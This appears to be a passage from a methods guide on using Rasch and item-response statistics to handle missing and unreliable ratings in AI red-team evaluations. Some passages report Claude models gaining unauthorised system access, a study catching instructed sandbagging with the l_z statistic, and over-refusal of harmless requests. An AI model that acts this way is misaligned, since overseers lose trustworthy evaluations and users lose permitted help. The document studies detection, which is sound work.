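An analyst can also model the gaps jointly with risk. *On the Treatment of Missing Item Responses in Educational Large-Scale Assessment Data* describes a version with two latent variables for each person, one for ability and one for the tendency to respond. For red-teaming, the second part of such a model could be:

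logit P(cell is filled) = ξ + c

Here ξ (xi) is a variant's tendency to have filled cells, and c is a term for the reviewer or prompt. The model estimates the correlation between ξ and θ. If sparsely rated variants tend to be riskier, the model raises the estimated risk of a variant with few ratings. *Cognitive Diagnosis Modeling Incorporating Item-Level Missing Data Mechanism* sorts respondents into a few classes of missingness instead of using a continuous scale.

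The first version assumes latent ignorability, meaning that once the model accounts for the latent variables and the recorded ratings, which ratings are missing does not depend on their values. This might hold if a developer restricts access to variants it considers risky overall. It fails for selective filing, where the reviewer sees each verdict before deciding whether to file it. The correlation between θ and ξ is also hard to estimate from a small panel. With 20 variants, its standard error would be about 0.23 even if θ and ξ were known exactly and unrelated.

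Filling the gaps with averages cannot replace a joint model. *Imputation by the mean score should be avoided*, a simulation study of patient questionnaires, advises against it in a Rasch analysis when the gaps are informative.

Weighting means counting a recorded rating more heavily if ratings like it were likely to go missing. In the filing example, where half of the safe results went unfiled, counting each filed safe result twice restores the true rate of 20%. The analyst must know the filing rates, which can't be calculated from the filed ratings alone but could be found by auditing the reviewer's raw logs.

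Stanford AIMS Lab's *Intervention*, a chapter on causal methods for AI evaluation, also describes a doubly robust estimator, which combines weights with predictions from a statistical model. In a rating matrix, it would estimate the average unsafe rate as:

average over all cells of [prediction + (filled / π) × (rating − prediction)]

"Filled" is 1 for a rated cell and 0 for an empty one, and π is the probability that the cell is filled. An empty cell contributes only its prediction. If either the predictions or the values of π are correct, the estimate is right on average, at least in large samples. Both the simple and the doubly robust weights become unstable when π is small, because a cell with a 1% chance of being filled has a weight of 100.

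Weights cannot represent cells that had no chance of being filled. An adaptive test that always picks the most informative prompt gives every other prompt a probability of zero at that step, so weighting works only if the test also picks some prompts at random. A developer that never lets outsiders test a checkpoint creates the same problem.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), for example, describes a search for cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The first pass covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a set that contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then ran an automated scan of about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others as severe. The other 472 million transcripts had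 no chance of being reviewed, so the result depends on the scan not having missed any incidents. Reviewing a random sample of them would have been only a rough check. Finding no incidents in 10,000 transcripts would rule out rates above about 3 in 10,000, but a rate just below that would still mean more than 100,000 incidents among the 472 million.

Calculating bounds requires a count of the missing ratings but no assumption about why they are missing. If reviewers have recorded 20 unsafe and 40 safe verdicts on 100 responses, the true number of unsafe verdicts is between 20 and 60. The bounds are very wide when the matrix is sparse. In the three-variant example, filling every empty cell with 0% and then with 100% puts A's average between 15% and 65% and C's between 25% and 75%, while B's stays at 25%. The only ranking this establishes is that C's average is at least as high as B's.

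Assuming a limit on how selective the filing was narrows the bounds, but errors add up along the links between variants. If the filing ratio could be anywhere from one half to 2 in each of the four filled cells, A's lead over C could be anywhere from −1.83 to 3.72 logits. It is often more useful to calculate how selective the filing would have to be to reverse a ranking. If only A's files are in doubt, A loses its lead once reviewer 1 is more than 2.6 times as likely to file an unsafe result as a safe one. This would require withholding at least 61% of A's safe results, and someone who knows how the reviewer works can judge whether that is plausible.

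### Why the recorded ratings cannot settle the question

Three explanations fit the record of 20 unsafe verdicts, 40 safe verdicts and 40 gaps equally well:

| What happened to the 40 missing verdicts | Unsafe among them | True unsafe rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The reviewer skipped responses at random | About 13 | 33% |
| The reviewer left out only safe results | 0 | 20% |
| The reviewer left out only unsafe results | 40 | 60% |

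A statistical test can show that gaps are not missing completely at random, for instance if they are concentrated in a few models. Without further assumptions, it cannot distinguish missing at random from missing not at random, because the difference depends on the missing ratings themselves. Other reviewers' verdicts might show that one reviewer's results for a variant are unusually high, but selective filing and stricter judgment of that variant can produce the same pattern.

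New ratings can show which explanation is right. If the 40 responses still exist, the organiser can pick 20 of them at random and have the same reviewer rate them. The reviewer would rate about seven unsafe if the skipping was random, and none or all 20 under the other two explanations.

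## Which diagnostics flag unreliable ratings?

Recorded ratings can be misleading, just as missing ones can. A reviewer may press the wrong button, an automated judge may misread a refusal, or a variant may respond differently when a prompt looks like a test. Fit statistics help find such problems by comparing each rating with the fitted model's prediction. They flag surprising ratings, which may or may not be wrong.

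### Residuals, infit and outfit

A residual is the observed rating minus the expected one. If y is 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe, and P is the model's probability of an unsafe verdict, the residual is y − P. An unsafe verdict has a residual of 0.5 if the model gave it an even chance, and 0.95 if the model gave it a 5% chance. Dividing by the rating's standard deviation gives the standardised residual:

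z = (y − P) / √[P(1 − P)]

Linacre and Wright (1994), in *Dichotomous Infit and Outfit Mean-Square Fit Statistics*, give the two usual ways to average the squares over N ratings:

outfit = Σ z² / N

infit = Σ (y − P)² / Σ P(1 − P)

Outfit is the unweighted mean of the z² values, while infit weights each value by P(1 − P), the rating's statistical information, which is largest when P is 50%. An analyst can calculate both for a reviewer, a variant or a prompt, and both should be near 1 if the statistical model is right.

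Suppose a reviewer gives five ratings, and the first is a surprise:

| Expected chance of unsafe | Rating | (y − P)² | P(1 − P) | z² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | Unsafe | 0.9025 | 0.0475 | 19.00 |
| 20% | Safe | 0.0400 | 0.1600 | 0.25 |
| 50% | Unsafe | 0.2500 | 0.2500 | 1.00 |
| 80% | Unsafe | 0.0400 | 0.1600 | 0.25 |
| 95% | Unsafe | 0.0025 | 0.0475 | 0.05 |
| Total | | 1.2350 | 0.6650 | 20.55 |

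Outfit is 20.55 / 5 = 4.11, and infit is 1.235 / 0.665 = 1.86. If the first rating had been safe, outfit would have been 0.32 and infit 0.50.

Outfit reacts more than infit to an unexpected unsafe verdict because the verdict adds (1 − P)/P to outfit's sum. That is 19 when P is 5%, 99 when it is 1% and 999 when it is 0.1%. The same verdict adds at most 1 to the numerator of infit. If a reviewer gives 99 ratings with P at 50% and one unsafe verdict with P at 1%, outfit is 1.98 but infit is only 1.04.

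Values above 1 mean that the ratings are noisier than the model expects, and values below 1 mean that they are too predictable. Linacre and Wright calculated both statistics for typical sets of 16 exam answers, ordered from the easiest question to the hardest. The last column below gives a rough equivalent for a safety reviewer:

| Exam answers | Outfit | Infit | Equivalent in safety ratings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
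| An ordinary mixture | 1.0 | 1.1 | A reviewer who behaves as the model expects |
| All right up to a point, then all wrong | 0.3 | 0.5 | Unsafe verdicts whenever P is above some level, and never below it |
| Wrong on the easiest question only, among those expected to be right | 3.8 | 1.0 | One safe verdict on a blatantly unsafe response |
| Right and wrong in alternation | 4.0 | 2.3 | Verdicts unrelated to the responses |
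| All answers reversed | 12.6 | 4.3 | A judge that records 1 for safe instead of unsafe |

A low value can indicate a problem, since a reviewer may have copied someone else's verdicts or two automated judges may run on the same underlying model. Imputation also lowers the statistics. If an analyst fills empty cells with the model's own predictions, every filled cell has a residual of zero. Filling a third of the matrix this way would cut the average outfit by a third, so the fit would look better without any new ratings.

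Severity alone does not cause misfit in these models. A reviewer who is equally strict with every variant can have an infit of 1, because the model already accounts for that strictness.

### How far from 1 is too far?

The most common rule comes from a one-page note, *What do Infit and Outfit, Mean-square and Standardized mean?* (Linacre, 2002). Under this rule, values from 0.5 to 1.5 are productive for measurement, values from 1.5 to 2.0 are unproductive but harmless, and values above 2.0 distort the results. Johansson (2025), in *Detecting item misfit in Rasch models*, observes that the rule does not seem to be based on simulations.

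The rule does not work for the five ratings above. A reviewer who followed the model perfectly would have an outfit of 0.32 about 58% of the time, because that is the result whenever the four ratings with P away from 50% have their more likely outcomes. Under the rule, this reviewer would count as too predictable. Such a reviewer would have an outfit of 4.11 or more about 10% of the time.

With more ratings the range becomes too wide instead. Müller (2020), in *Item fit statistics for Rasch analysis*, simulated exams that fitted the Rasch model, with 150 to 10,000 people and 10 to 20 questions. The 0.5–1.5 range was appropriate only for tests with at most about 150 people and 10 questions. A range of 0.7–1.3 suited samples of about 200. An older formula by Smith and colleagues narrows the range as the number of ratings, n, grows:

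infit: 1 ± 2/√n

outfit: 1 ± 6/√n

Take the earlier plan in which ten reviewers rate twenty variants on 400 prompts and fill a tenth of the matrix. Applied to that plan, the formulas give:

| What the analyst is checking | Ratings | Infit range | Outfit range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One prompt | 20 | 0.55–1.45 | 0–2.34 |
| One variant | 400 | 0.90–1.10 | 0.70–1.30 |
| One reviewer | 800 | 0.93–1.07 | 0.79–1.21 |

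A reviewer with an infit of 1.3 would pass the usual rule but fall far outside the range for 800 ratings. These figures are approximate because the formulas are for exam questions. Even for exam questions, Müller found the infit formula reliable only when the residuals were calculated in a particular way.

The usual calculation uses each person's estimated ability, which is based partly on the answer being checked. This shifts the estimate towards that answer and makes the residual too small. In Müller's simulations, the average outfit was 0.91 with 10 questions and 0.96 with 20, however many people took the test. With 10 questions and 1,000 people, significance tests at the 5% level wrongly flagged 15–19% of sound questions on outfit and 24–40% on infit. Müller recommends calculating P from the person's total score instead, as in conditional maximum likelihood. This returned the averages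 to 1.00 and reduced false alarms to about 5% or less.

Müller's average outfit values are close to one minus the number of parameters per rating, a formula that gives 0.90 and 0.95. By that rough guide, the plan with 8,000 ratings and 428 free parameters would have an average outfit of about 0.95.

Simulation can take account of all this at once. The procedure, a parametric bootstrap, has four steps:

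1. Fit the model to the real ratings.
2. Use the estimates to generate artificial ratings in the same filled cells, so that every artificial reviewer follows the model.
3. Refit the model to the artificial ratings and calculate each reviewer's infit.
4. Repeat a few hundred times, and take the range that contains, say, 95% of each reviewer's simulated values.

The cutoffs then reflect the actual gaps and are specific to each reviewer or prompt. In one of Johansson's examples with 400 respondents, the infit range was 0.91–1.12 for one question and 0.80–1.19 for another, while the formula gives 0.90–1.10 for both. Wolfe (2013), in *A bootstrap approach to evaluating person and item fit*, compared simulated cutoffs with rules of thumb on three datasets and concluded that the rules can flag too many or too few people and questions.

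Guo and Wind (2021), in *An Iterative Parametric Bootstrap Approach to Evaluating Rater Fit*, tested simulated cutoffs on raters and found that the basic procedure produced many false alarms and missed many faulty raters. This is probably because faulty raters affect the estimates in step 1, and therefore the artificial data. An iterative version did better than both the basic procedure and the rules of thumb.

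Johansson tried to find one faulty question among 20. With 250 respondents, infit with simulated cutoffs caught it about 97% of the time if its difficulty matched the average person's ability, but only 71% if it was two logits easier. Outfit did so much worse throughout that Johansson questions whether it is useful for this purpose. With 1,000 or more respondents, false alarms became a problem.

*Rasch Power Analysis* describes how smaller and smaller departures from 1 become statistically significant as ratings accumulate. By the formula above, an infit of 1.1 is about one standard error from 1 with 100 ratings and ten standard errors from 1 with 10,000. An automated judge can easily produce 10,000 ratings, so a statistically significant misfit may be too small to matter. The analyst should therefore report the size of the misfit as well as its significance.

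### Why sparse ratings hide misfit

A model can only misfit if there are more data than parameters. The three-variant example has as many free parameters as filled cells, so a program would report an infit and outfit of exactly 1.00 for both reviewers. These values normally indicate perfect agreement with the model, but here any other rates between 0% and 100% would produce them too.

Suppose that reviewer 1 now rates C as well and flags 40 of 100 responses. The original fit predicted about 14. The refitted model gives:

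| Cell | Observed unsafe | Fitted | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, reviewer 1 | 30 | 30.0 | 0 |
| B, reviewer 1 | 10 | 16.4 | −6.4 |
| B, reviewer 2 | 40 | 33.6 | +6.4 |
| C, reviewer 1 | 40 | 33.6 | +6.4 |
| C, reviewer 2 | 50 | 56.4 | −6.4 |

The squared differences, each divided by the variance of its cell, add up to about 8.4. If the model were right, a total at least that large would occur by chance only about 0.4% of the time, so at least one reviewer was probably not equally strict with B and C.

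We cannot tell from the four differences which rating is unreliable, because they must all be the same size. The fitted totals for each variant and each reviewer have to match the observed totals. Reviewer 1 may have been too lenient with B or too strict with C, or reviewer 2 may have been too strict with B or too lenient with C.

Infit does not detect the problem, which is in the cell totals. Its values are 0.96 for reviewer 1 and 1.06 for reviewer 2 because it averages over individual responses, and within a cell those vary about as much as the model predicts.

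In a connected table of variants by reviewers, the number of independent checks on the cell totals is:

filled cells − (variants + reviewers − 1)

With ten variants and five reviewers, it takes at least 14 ratings to connect the design, and having only 14 leaves no checks. Filling 25 of the 50 cells leaves 11 checks, and filling all 50 leaves 36. An organiser who wants to test the reviewers as well as compare the variants needs more overlap than the minimum that connects the design.

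Simulations of less extreme gaps are more encouraging. In *The Effects of Incomplete Rating Designs in Combination With Rater Effects*, Wind and Jones (2019) could detect severity, leniency and overuse of the middle categories under three kinds of incomplete design. *Detecting Rater Biases in Sparse Rater-Mediated Assessment Networks* (2021) reports the same for raters who are biased towards particular students. But sensitivity varied with the design in both studies, and in Wind and Jones's it also depended on the statistic and the proportion of faulty raters.

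*Does Sparseness Matter?* (Wind, Jones and Grajeda, 2023) compared the many-facet Rasch model with generalizability theory, which divides the variation in ratings among sources such as raters and tasks. In sparse data from simulated exams, the Rasch model revealed bias and overuse of the middle categories more readily. This is a reason to prefer it for checking reviewers, although the study did not test it on safety ratings.

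### Matching the statistic to the fault

No single statistic detects every fault. The main ones to check are:

| Reviewer's fault | Statistic | Sign of trouble |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Erratic ratings | Infit and outfit | Above the simulated range |
| Central tendency | Correlation between residuals and expected ratings; spread of the reviewer's thresholds | Negative correlation; thresholds far apart |
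| Bias towards one variant | Standardised difference for that reviewer's ratings of the variant | Far from zero |
| Drift | Average residual in each period | A trend or a sudden jump |

**Erratic ratings.** Infit is the natural first check, but it depends on which transcripts the reviewer saw. When P is exactly 50%, z² is 1 whatever the verdict, so infit can't distinguish a careful reviewer from one who tossed a coin. A shared set of transcripts should include both clear-cut and borderline ones, because careful reviewers almost never get clear-cut transcripts wrong, which makes erratic reviewers easier to find, while borderline transcripts are better for comparing severities.

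**Central tendency** is a reviewer's overuse of the middle levels of a rubric. It can't occur with safe-or-unsafe verdicts, which have no middle level. The traditional advice, for example in Linacre's *Diagnosing Misfit*, associates low infit with overuse of the middle categories and high infit with overuse of the extremes. *Detecting Rater Centrality Effects in Performance Assessments* (Jin and Eckes, 2022) shows that these associations can be reversed.

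They simulated 25 raters using a five-point scale. Two raters marked each performance, so most of the table was empty. To give the raters different degrees of central tendency, they multiplied the thresholds by a number ω (omega) for each rater. In the notation used here, their model is:

log[P(k) / P(k−1)] = θ + s + e − ω × τ(k)

If ω is 2, the thresholds are twice as far apart and the middle categories cover more of the scale. An ω below 1 favours the extremes. Jin and Eckes then measured how well four statistics tracked the true ω. The table gives average correlations for 1,000 examinees and four scoring criteria, such as fluency or content, with increasingly different difficulties:

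| Statistic | Criteria at ±1 logit | ±1.5 logits | ±2 logits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Infit | −0.71 | −0.04 | +0.60 |
| Correlation of residuals with expected ratings | −0.98 | −0.98 | −0.98 |
| Spread of the rater's thresholds | +0.98 | +0.98 | +0.98 |
| Spread of the rater's raw scores | −0.93 | −0.95 | −0.96 |

Infit was a fair indicator at first, then became useless, and finally pointed in the wrong direction. Average infit for the rater with the strongest central tendency rose from 0.90 to 1.17 to 1.45.

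This happens because infit depends on how far the expected ratings are from the middle of the scale. If the criteria are similar in difficulty, most expected ratings are near 3 on a scale of 1 to 5, and a rater who keeps giving 3s has small residuals. If some criteria are very easy and others very hard, many expected ratings are near 1 or 5, and the same rater has large residuals. Red-team prompts can range from plain requests to powerful jailbreaks, so ratings of them may resemble the condition in which infit moved in the wrong direction.

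The correlation between residuals and expected ratings avoids this problem. A central rater gives lower ratings than expected when the expected rating is high and higher ratings when it is low, so the correlation is negative. It would be −1 for a reviewer who gave every response the same rating. The psychiatrist who gave 332 of 360 responses a 2 came close to this.

Random ratings also make the correlation negative. The analyst can tell the two faults apart by the spread of the reviewer's raw ratings, which is small for a central reviewer but usually not for a random one.

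Jin and Eckes also analysed a German speaking exam where 31 raters scored 1,347 people on tasks with either a three- or a four-level scale. A rater with a central tendency on one scale should tend to show it on the other. The spread of raters' raw scores correlated at 0.76 between the two scales and the spread of their thresholds at 0.57, but infit correlated at only 0.09. Nobody knows the raters' true tendencies, but the low infit correlation is good evidence that infit was not measuring a stable habit.

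**Bias towards one variant.** As the example with reviewer 1 and variant C showed, infit can miss this fault. The analyst should total the reviewer's verdicts on each variant instead:

z(cell) = (observed unsafe − expected unsafe) / √Σ P(1 − P)

Ten reviewers and twenty variants give up to 200 such values. If they behaved like independent normal scores, about ten would fall outside ±2 by chance, so it makes sense to check the largest values first. A large value may reflect a reviewer's expertise rather than prejudice. For example, if a biologist flags one variant far more often than the model predicts, the variant may have a weakness in biology that other reviewers could not recognise.

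Infit ignores the order of the ratings, so it can also miss drift, a change in a reviewer's severity over time. Suppose a reviewer rates 400 responses, each with a 25% expected chance of being unsafe, and flags 60 of the first 200 but 40 of the last 200. The total of 100 matches the expected number, and infit is exactly 1.00. But the two halves differ by 20 flags, about 2.3 standard errors, which suggests that the reviewer became more lenient. Drift may not be common. In *Using video-based examiner score comparison and adjustment (VESCA)*, Yeates, Maluf and colleagues (2023) mention an earlier clinical exam in which they found only slight evidence of it.

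The variant can change too. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* compares a commercially hosted model's answers from two months apart and finds that the verdicts differed on 33.6% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness. The researchers expected 2.0% from ordinary variation and concluded that the model behind the name had changed. The evidence for this is weaker than those figures suggest, because the researchers also report that models typically disagreed with themselves on 25% of TruthfulQA questions when tested repeatedly. Re-rating stored transcripts avoids this ambiguity, because only the reviewer can have changed.

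### Is a variant's pattern of responses plausible?

Person-fit statistics test a whole pattern of responses instead of single ratings. Psychologists developed them to find exam candidates who cheated or answered carelessly, for example those who failed easy questions and passed hard ones. In safety testing, the "person" is the variant. A common statistic is l_z, which compares the log-likelihood of the variant's responses with the value the model expects:

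l_z = (ℓ − E) / √V

E = Σ [P ln P + (1 − P) ln(1 − P)]

V = Σ P(1 − P) [ln(P / (1 − P))]²

Here ℓ is the log-likelihood, E is its expected value and V is its variance. A strongly negative l_z means the pattern is improbable for a variant with that θ. If the five ratings in the first example were one variant's results on five prompts, ℓ would be −4.19, E −2.09 and V 1.44, so l_z would be −1.75. If the first rating were safe instead, l_z would be +0.71.

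*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* uses l_z to look for sandbagging, in which a model behaves differently under test than it normally would. The researchers told models to be unusually cautious on either all or some of 196 HarmBench prompts. They flagged any run with an l_z of −0.87 or less, a cutoff that 10% of 171 ordinary models also met. Under a standard normal distribution, the 10% cutoff would have been −1.28, which is another reason to set cutoffs from data.

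The researchers used three versions of the instructions, with 10 or 11 runs for each version and type of caution:

| Where the extra caution applied | Runs flagged | Share | Range across versions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One category of harm | 28 of 31 | 90% | 80–100% |
| Only when a trigger was present | 29 of 30 | 97% | 90–100% |
| Every prompt | 11 of 31 | 35% | 18–70% |

Selective caution produces an odd pattern in which the model refuses some requests it would normally accept while accepting others that are no more harmful. Uniform caution mostly makes the model look like a safer model, and l_z usually doesn't flag it because l_z is calculated relative to the model's own estimated θ. Uniform caution lowered estimated risk by a median of 1.69 logits, compared with 0.24 to 0.35 for selective caution.

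A second check detects the shift in θ. The researchers gave each model a 40-prompt test and compared the result with an earlier estimate for the same model. This comparison flagged 84% of the uniform runs. Together, the two checks flagged 94–97% of runs of each type.

These figures are impressive, but the 10% false-alarm rate applies to l_z alone, and the second check can only add false alarms. That check also needs an earlier estimate from normal behaviour, so it would not detect a variant that had been equally cautious in every previous test. The researchers acknowledge that models following an instruction may be easier to catch than models trained to deceive, and that they did not test models trained to evade detection.

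A flag is also weaker evidence than the detection rates suggest. Suppose one of 20 variants behaves selectively under test. With a 90% detection rate and a 10% false-alarm rate, the analyst would expect 0.9 correct flags and 1.9 false ones, so only about a third of flags would be correct. A flag is therefore a reason to examine a variant more closely, but not enough to accuse it of behaving selectively.

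The test still worked with fewer prompts, which is encouraging for sparse matrices. With one version of the instructions, it caught all 11 runs that targeted a category when it used 100 prompts, and 10 of 11 when it used all 196. But l_z would be less reliable in a small red-team exercise, where the estimates of P would not come from a large calibration.

The same statistic, l_z, can test reviewers. Aubin, St-Onge and Renaud (2018), in *Detecting rater bias using a person-fit statistic*, simulated a clinical exam with known question parameters and overwrote up to 60% of some raters' marks to make those raters severe or lenient. On average, l_z detected 84% of the severe raters but only 31% of the lenient ones. Most of the original marks were already passes, so overwriting a random mark with a pass often left it unchanged.

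Safety ratings have the same imbalance in reverse, because most verdicts on a well-defended variant are "safe". Fit statistics therefore detect a judge that wrongly flags harmless responses more easily than one that misses harmful responses, since the latter mostly agrees with the other judges. Missing harmful responses is also the more dangerous fault. A better test for it is to give the judge responses that experts have confirmed to be harmful.

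### What to do with a flagged rating

The first step is to read the transcript and check the log. This may reveal a clerical error, such as a reversed code, or a verdict that clearly contradicts the rubric. If the verdict looks defensible, a second reviewer can rate the same response without seeing the first verdict.

The next step is to measure how much the flagged rating affects the results. Linacre's 2002 note recommends treating suspect responses as missing, refitting the model and checking how the estimates change. The report should give the results with and without the flagged rating, along with the reason for the flag, so that readers can see whether the ranking depends on that rating.

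Sources of misfit are best removed one at a time, starting with the largest values. The average infit stays close to 1, so one very noisy reviewer lowers the other reviewers' infit and makes them look too predictable. In one of Johansson's simulations, with three faulty questions among 20, a related test wrongly flagged some sound questions as too predictable in up to 21% of runs.

Removing misfits sometimes changes very little. In the clinical exam that Yeates and colleagues studied, 11 of 126 students had values above 1.5, including two between 2.0 and 2.3. Leaving out those two changed the other students' score adjustments by a median of 0.05% of the scale, so the researchers kept them.

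*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* excluded raters whose infit or outfit was outside 0.5–1.5. Its main finding, that people and language models find different summaries hard to judge, did not change, because the correlation between the two groups' average residuals was weak both before the exclusion (0.145) and after it (0.108). But the researchers did not refit the model after excluding the raters, so their check could not show whether those raters had distorted the estimates of quality or severity.

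Neither result guarantees that removing ratings will be harmless in a sparse red-team matrix. Two of 126 students, with 16 tasks each, are a small part of an exam, but in the original three-variant example, removing either reviewer's ratings of B would make it impossible to compare A with C. In a simulation by Wind and Jones, which Linacre quotes in *Missing and sparse data considerations*, misfit within the linking set had little effect on the estimates for examinees and tasks. If that holds here, keeping a doubtful link may do less harm than cutting it.

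Linacre and Wright suggest keeping the ratings and widening the error bars as an alternative to deletion. They multiply the standard error by the square root of the infit or outfit, whichever is larger, if that value is above 1. For the reviewer with an outfit of 4.11, this would roughly double the standard error.

Automatically deleting surprising ratings would be especially dangerous in safety work. In an exam, a weak candidate's correct answer to a very hard question may be a lucky guess, and removing it can improve the estimate of ability. But when a well-defended variant gives dangerous instructions, that is a real failure, however unlikely it was under the statistical model. A red-teamer who discovers a new attack will often have a high outfit because the attack causes failures the statistical model didn't predict.

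Deleting a verdict as an outlier can also have a large effect on θ. Suppose a reviewer of average severity rates 100 responses and finds one unsafe. With Warm's estimator, the variant's estimated unsafe rate is about 1.5%. If the analyst deletes the unsafe verdict, the estimate falls to 0.5%, and the data no longer contain any direct evidence of the failure.

Analysts should remove a rating only for a reason found in the transcript or log, never because the rating is surprising. They should also list confirmed dangerous responses separately alongside the risk estimates, because an average over hundreds of ordinary prompts can hide a single serious failure.

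## Does one number capture a model's risk?

If different hazards don't share one risk scale, a variant's estimated θ depends on which hazards its reviewers happened to test, and the effect can be large.

Take two invented variants, P and Q. P's risk is 0 logits on cybercrime prompts and −2 on biology prompts, so a reviewer of average severity would flag 50% and 12% of its responses. Q has the opposite profile. If all the prompts are equally strong, the overall rates depend on the mix:

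| Prompts the reviewers used | P | Q |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% cybercrime, 20% biology | 42% | 20% |
| Half and half | 31% | 31% |
| 20% cybercrime, 80% biology | 20% | 42% |

P's estimated θ is −0.31 with the first mix and −1.42 with the last, a difference of 1.1 logits. Terms for prompt strength don't correct for this, because the two kinds of prompt are equally strong on average. In a full matrix, P and Q would at least face the same mix, but when ratings are missing, each variant can have a different one.

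### How to test for a single trait

Factor analysis starts from the correlations between prompts, or between benchmarks, across many variants. If one trait drives the ratings, variants that fail one prompt tend to fail the others, and a single factor reproduces most of the correlations. An eigenvalue measures how much variation a factor or component accounts for, in units where one prompt's variation counts as 1. A first eigenvalue much larger than the second suggests a single trait.

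A multidimensional latent-trait model gives each variant several risk parameters. With two, the binary model becomes:

logit P(unsafe) = a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + s + e

In an exploratory version, the data determine how much each prompt depends on each trait. In a confirmatory version, the analyst decides this in advance, for example by assigning cybercrime prompts to θ₁ and biology prompts to θ₂. The analyst then hides some ratings and checks whether the extra trait helps predict them.

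Analysts can also check the residuals of a one-trait model, which should be noise if one trait is enough. If variants that do worse than expected on one biology prompt also do worse than expected on the others, those prompts share something that θ leaves out. Yen's Q3 is the correlation between the residuals of two prompts, and analysts can use principal component analysis to look for groups of prompts whose residuals are correlated.

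Some grouping appears by chance. *More about Critical Eigenvalue Sizes (Variances) in Standardized-Residual Principal Components Analysis (PCA)* cites Gilles Raîche's finding that the largest residual eigenvalue ranged from 1.4 to 2.1 in data that fitted a Rasch model. Chou and Wang, in *Checking dimensionality in item response models with principal component analysis*, argue against a popular cutoff of 1.5, which came from data with 500 people and 30 questions. As with infit, it is better to simulate the cutoff for the design at hand, and the software in McGrane's *Simulation-based checks of Rasch diagnostics* can simulate many-facet data. When a value exceeds the cutoff, Winsteps' *Dimensionality* page advises reading the items at the two extremes to interpret it. Items that differ as much as height and weight belong on separate scales, while items that differ only as much as addition and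 subtraction can stay together.

All of these checks need variants with ratings on both kinds of prompt. If biologists rate half the variants and security experts rate the other half, the data contain no information about how biological risk and cybercrime risk are correlated. Random gaps can also leave too little overlap. If ten reviewers rate twenty variants but fill only a random tenth of the matrix, any two prompts share only about two combinations of variant and reviewer, which is too few to estimate a correlation.

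Gaps can also make the correlations inconsistent with each other, because each one is calculated from a different set of variants. Prompt 1 might correlate at 0.9 with both prompt 2 and prompt 3, while prompts 2 and 3 correlate at −0.9. That can't happen in complete data, and it produces an eigenvalue of −0.8, which is a negative amount of variation. Suanthong found this problem in data from about 4,000 people and 457 questions, where nobody had answered every question. Two of the three components had large negative eigenvalues, −56 and −107.

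The US nursing licence exam also has a very sparse matrix, because each candidate answers a small part of a large question pool. O'Neill (2005), in *Assessing the Unidimensionality of the NCLEX RN*, notes that estimating ability from such data has become routine, but the Rasch model still requires a single trait. Wind and Schumacker (2020) observe that researchers had not fully considered how missing data affect residual checks of this requirement. Failing to find a second trait in a sparse red-team matrix is weak evidence that there is only one.

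### What safety benchmarks show

Studies of safety benchmarks have an easier task because few scores are missing from their tables. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* estimated each AI model's ability on eight benchmarks, then ran a factor analysis on the 134 models with complete results. One factor explained 47% of the variation between models, two explained 69% and three 77%. The paper uses three factors, labelled refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm.

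The over-refusal benchmark tests whether models answer harmless requests that look harmful. Its scores lie at the opposite end of the strictness factor from scores for refusing harmful requests. Models that did well on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both test refusal of harmful requests, tended to do badly on the over-refusal benchmark, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. One number can describe this pattern, but the three scores partly cancel when averaged. Reversing the over-refusal score prevents this, but the average then measures strictness, and a model can raise it by refusing harmless requests.

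The same problem affects θ, which will be very low for a variant that refuses almost everything. Stanford AIMS Lab therefore recommends including harmless prompts in any red-team test. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) replace the one-way scale with a model in which the chance of success is highest when a tendency falls within an ideal band and drops on either side. They tested it on tendencies such as risk aversion, and it would suit refusal if the aim were to score overall behaviour rather than harm alone.

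The factor analysis did not settle the number of factors. One version of a test that compares the eigenvalues with those of random data kept three factors, and another kept two. The researchers also fitted multidimensional models directly to the responses to 5,055 prompts. Adding a second trait greatly improved predictions for held-out models, a third helped about half as much, and a fourth added little. Two traits scored best on a criterion that penalises extra parameters. The researchers regard "at least two" as the robust conclusion and say that the factor names only summarise which benchmarks group together.

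Another reason to doubt the third factor is that it might partly reflect how its two benchmarks are scored. AdvBench and Health-ORSC are the only ones of the eight scored by string matching, which looks for set phrases in a response. The name "contextual harm" is also surprising, because AdvBench tests whether a model refuses harmful requests.

*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* asks whether HarmBench by itself measures a single ability to refuse harmful requests. The audit used results for 81 AI models on 398 prompts, of three types. Standard prompts make a direct request, contextual prompts embed it in a longer scenario, and copyright prompts ask for protected text. The researchers repeatedly hid 20% of the results and had competing models predict them. They scored the predictions by log-loss, the average of −ln(probability given to the actual result), where lower is better. The last column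 below converts it back into a typical probability:

| Model | Traits | Log-loss | Probability given to the actual result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2PL | 1 | 0.470 | 62.5% |
| Rasch | 1 | 0.330 | 71.9% |
| 3PL (2PL with a minimum pass rate for each prompt) | 1 | 0.322 | 72.5% |
| Rasch, one trait per prompt type | 3 | 0.263 | 76.9% |
| 2PL, one trait per prompt type | 3 | 0.258 | 77.3% |
| 2PL, one trait per area of harm | 7 | 0.255 | 77.5% |

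The fitting procedure probably failed to find the best values for the one-trait 2PL model. This model includes the Rasch model as a special case, so its best fit should match the training data at least as well as the Rasch model does, but the fit here was much worse. The other one-trait models, at about 72%, are a fairer comparison for the three-trait models, which show a modest but consistent improvement at about 77%.

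Copyright prompts account for much of the improvement from using more than one trait. The standard and contextual traits correlated at 0.79 with each other, but at only 0.45 and 0.60 with the copyright trait. According to the paper, this is because reproducing protected text depends mostly on what a model has memorised. Without the copyright prompts, two traits still predicted better than one in all five trials, but the typical probability rose by only about one percentage point. That comparison also relied on the one-trait 2PL model, so the evidence for separating direct requests from contextual ones is weaker.

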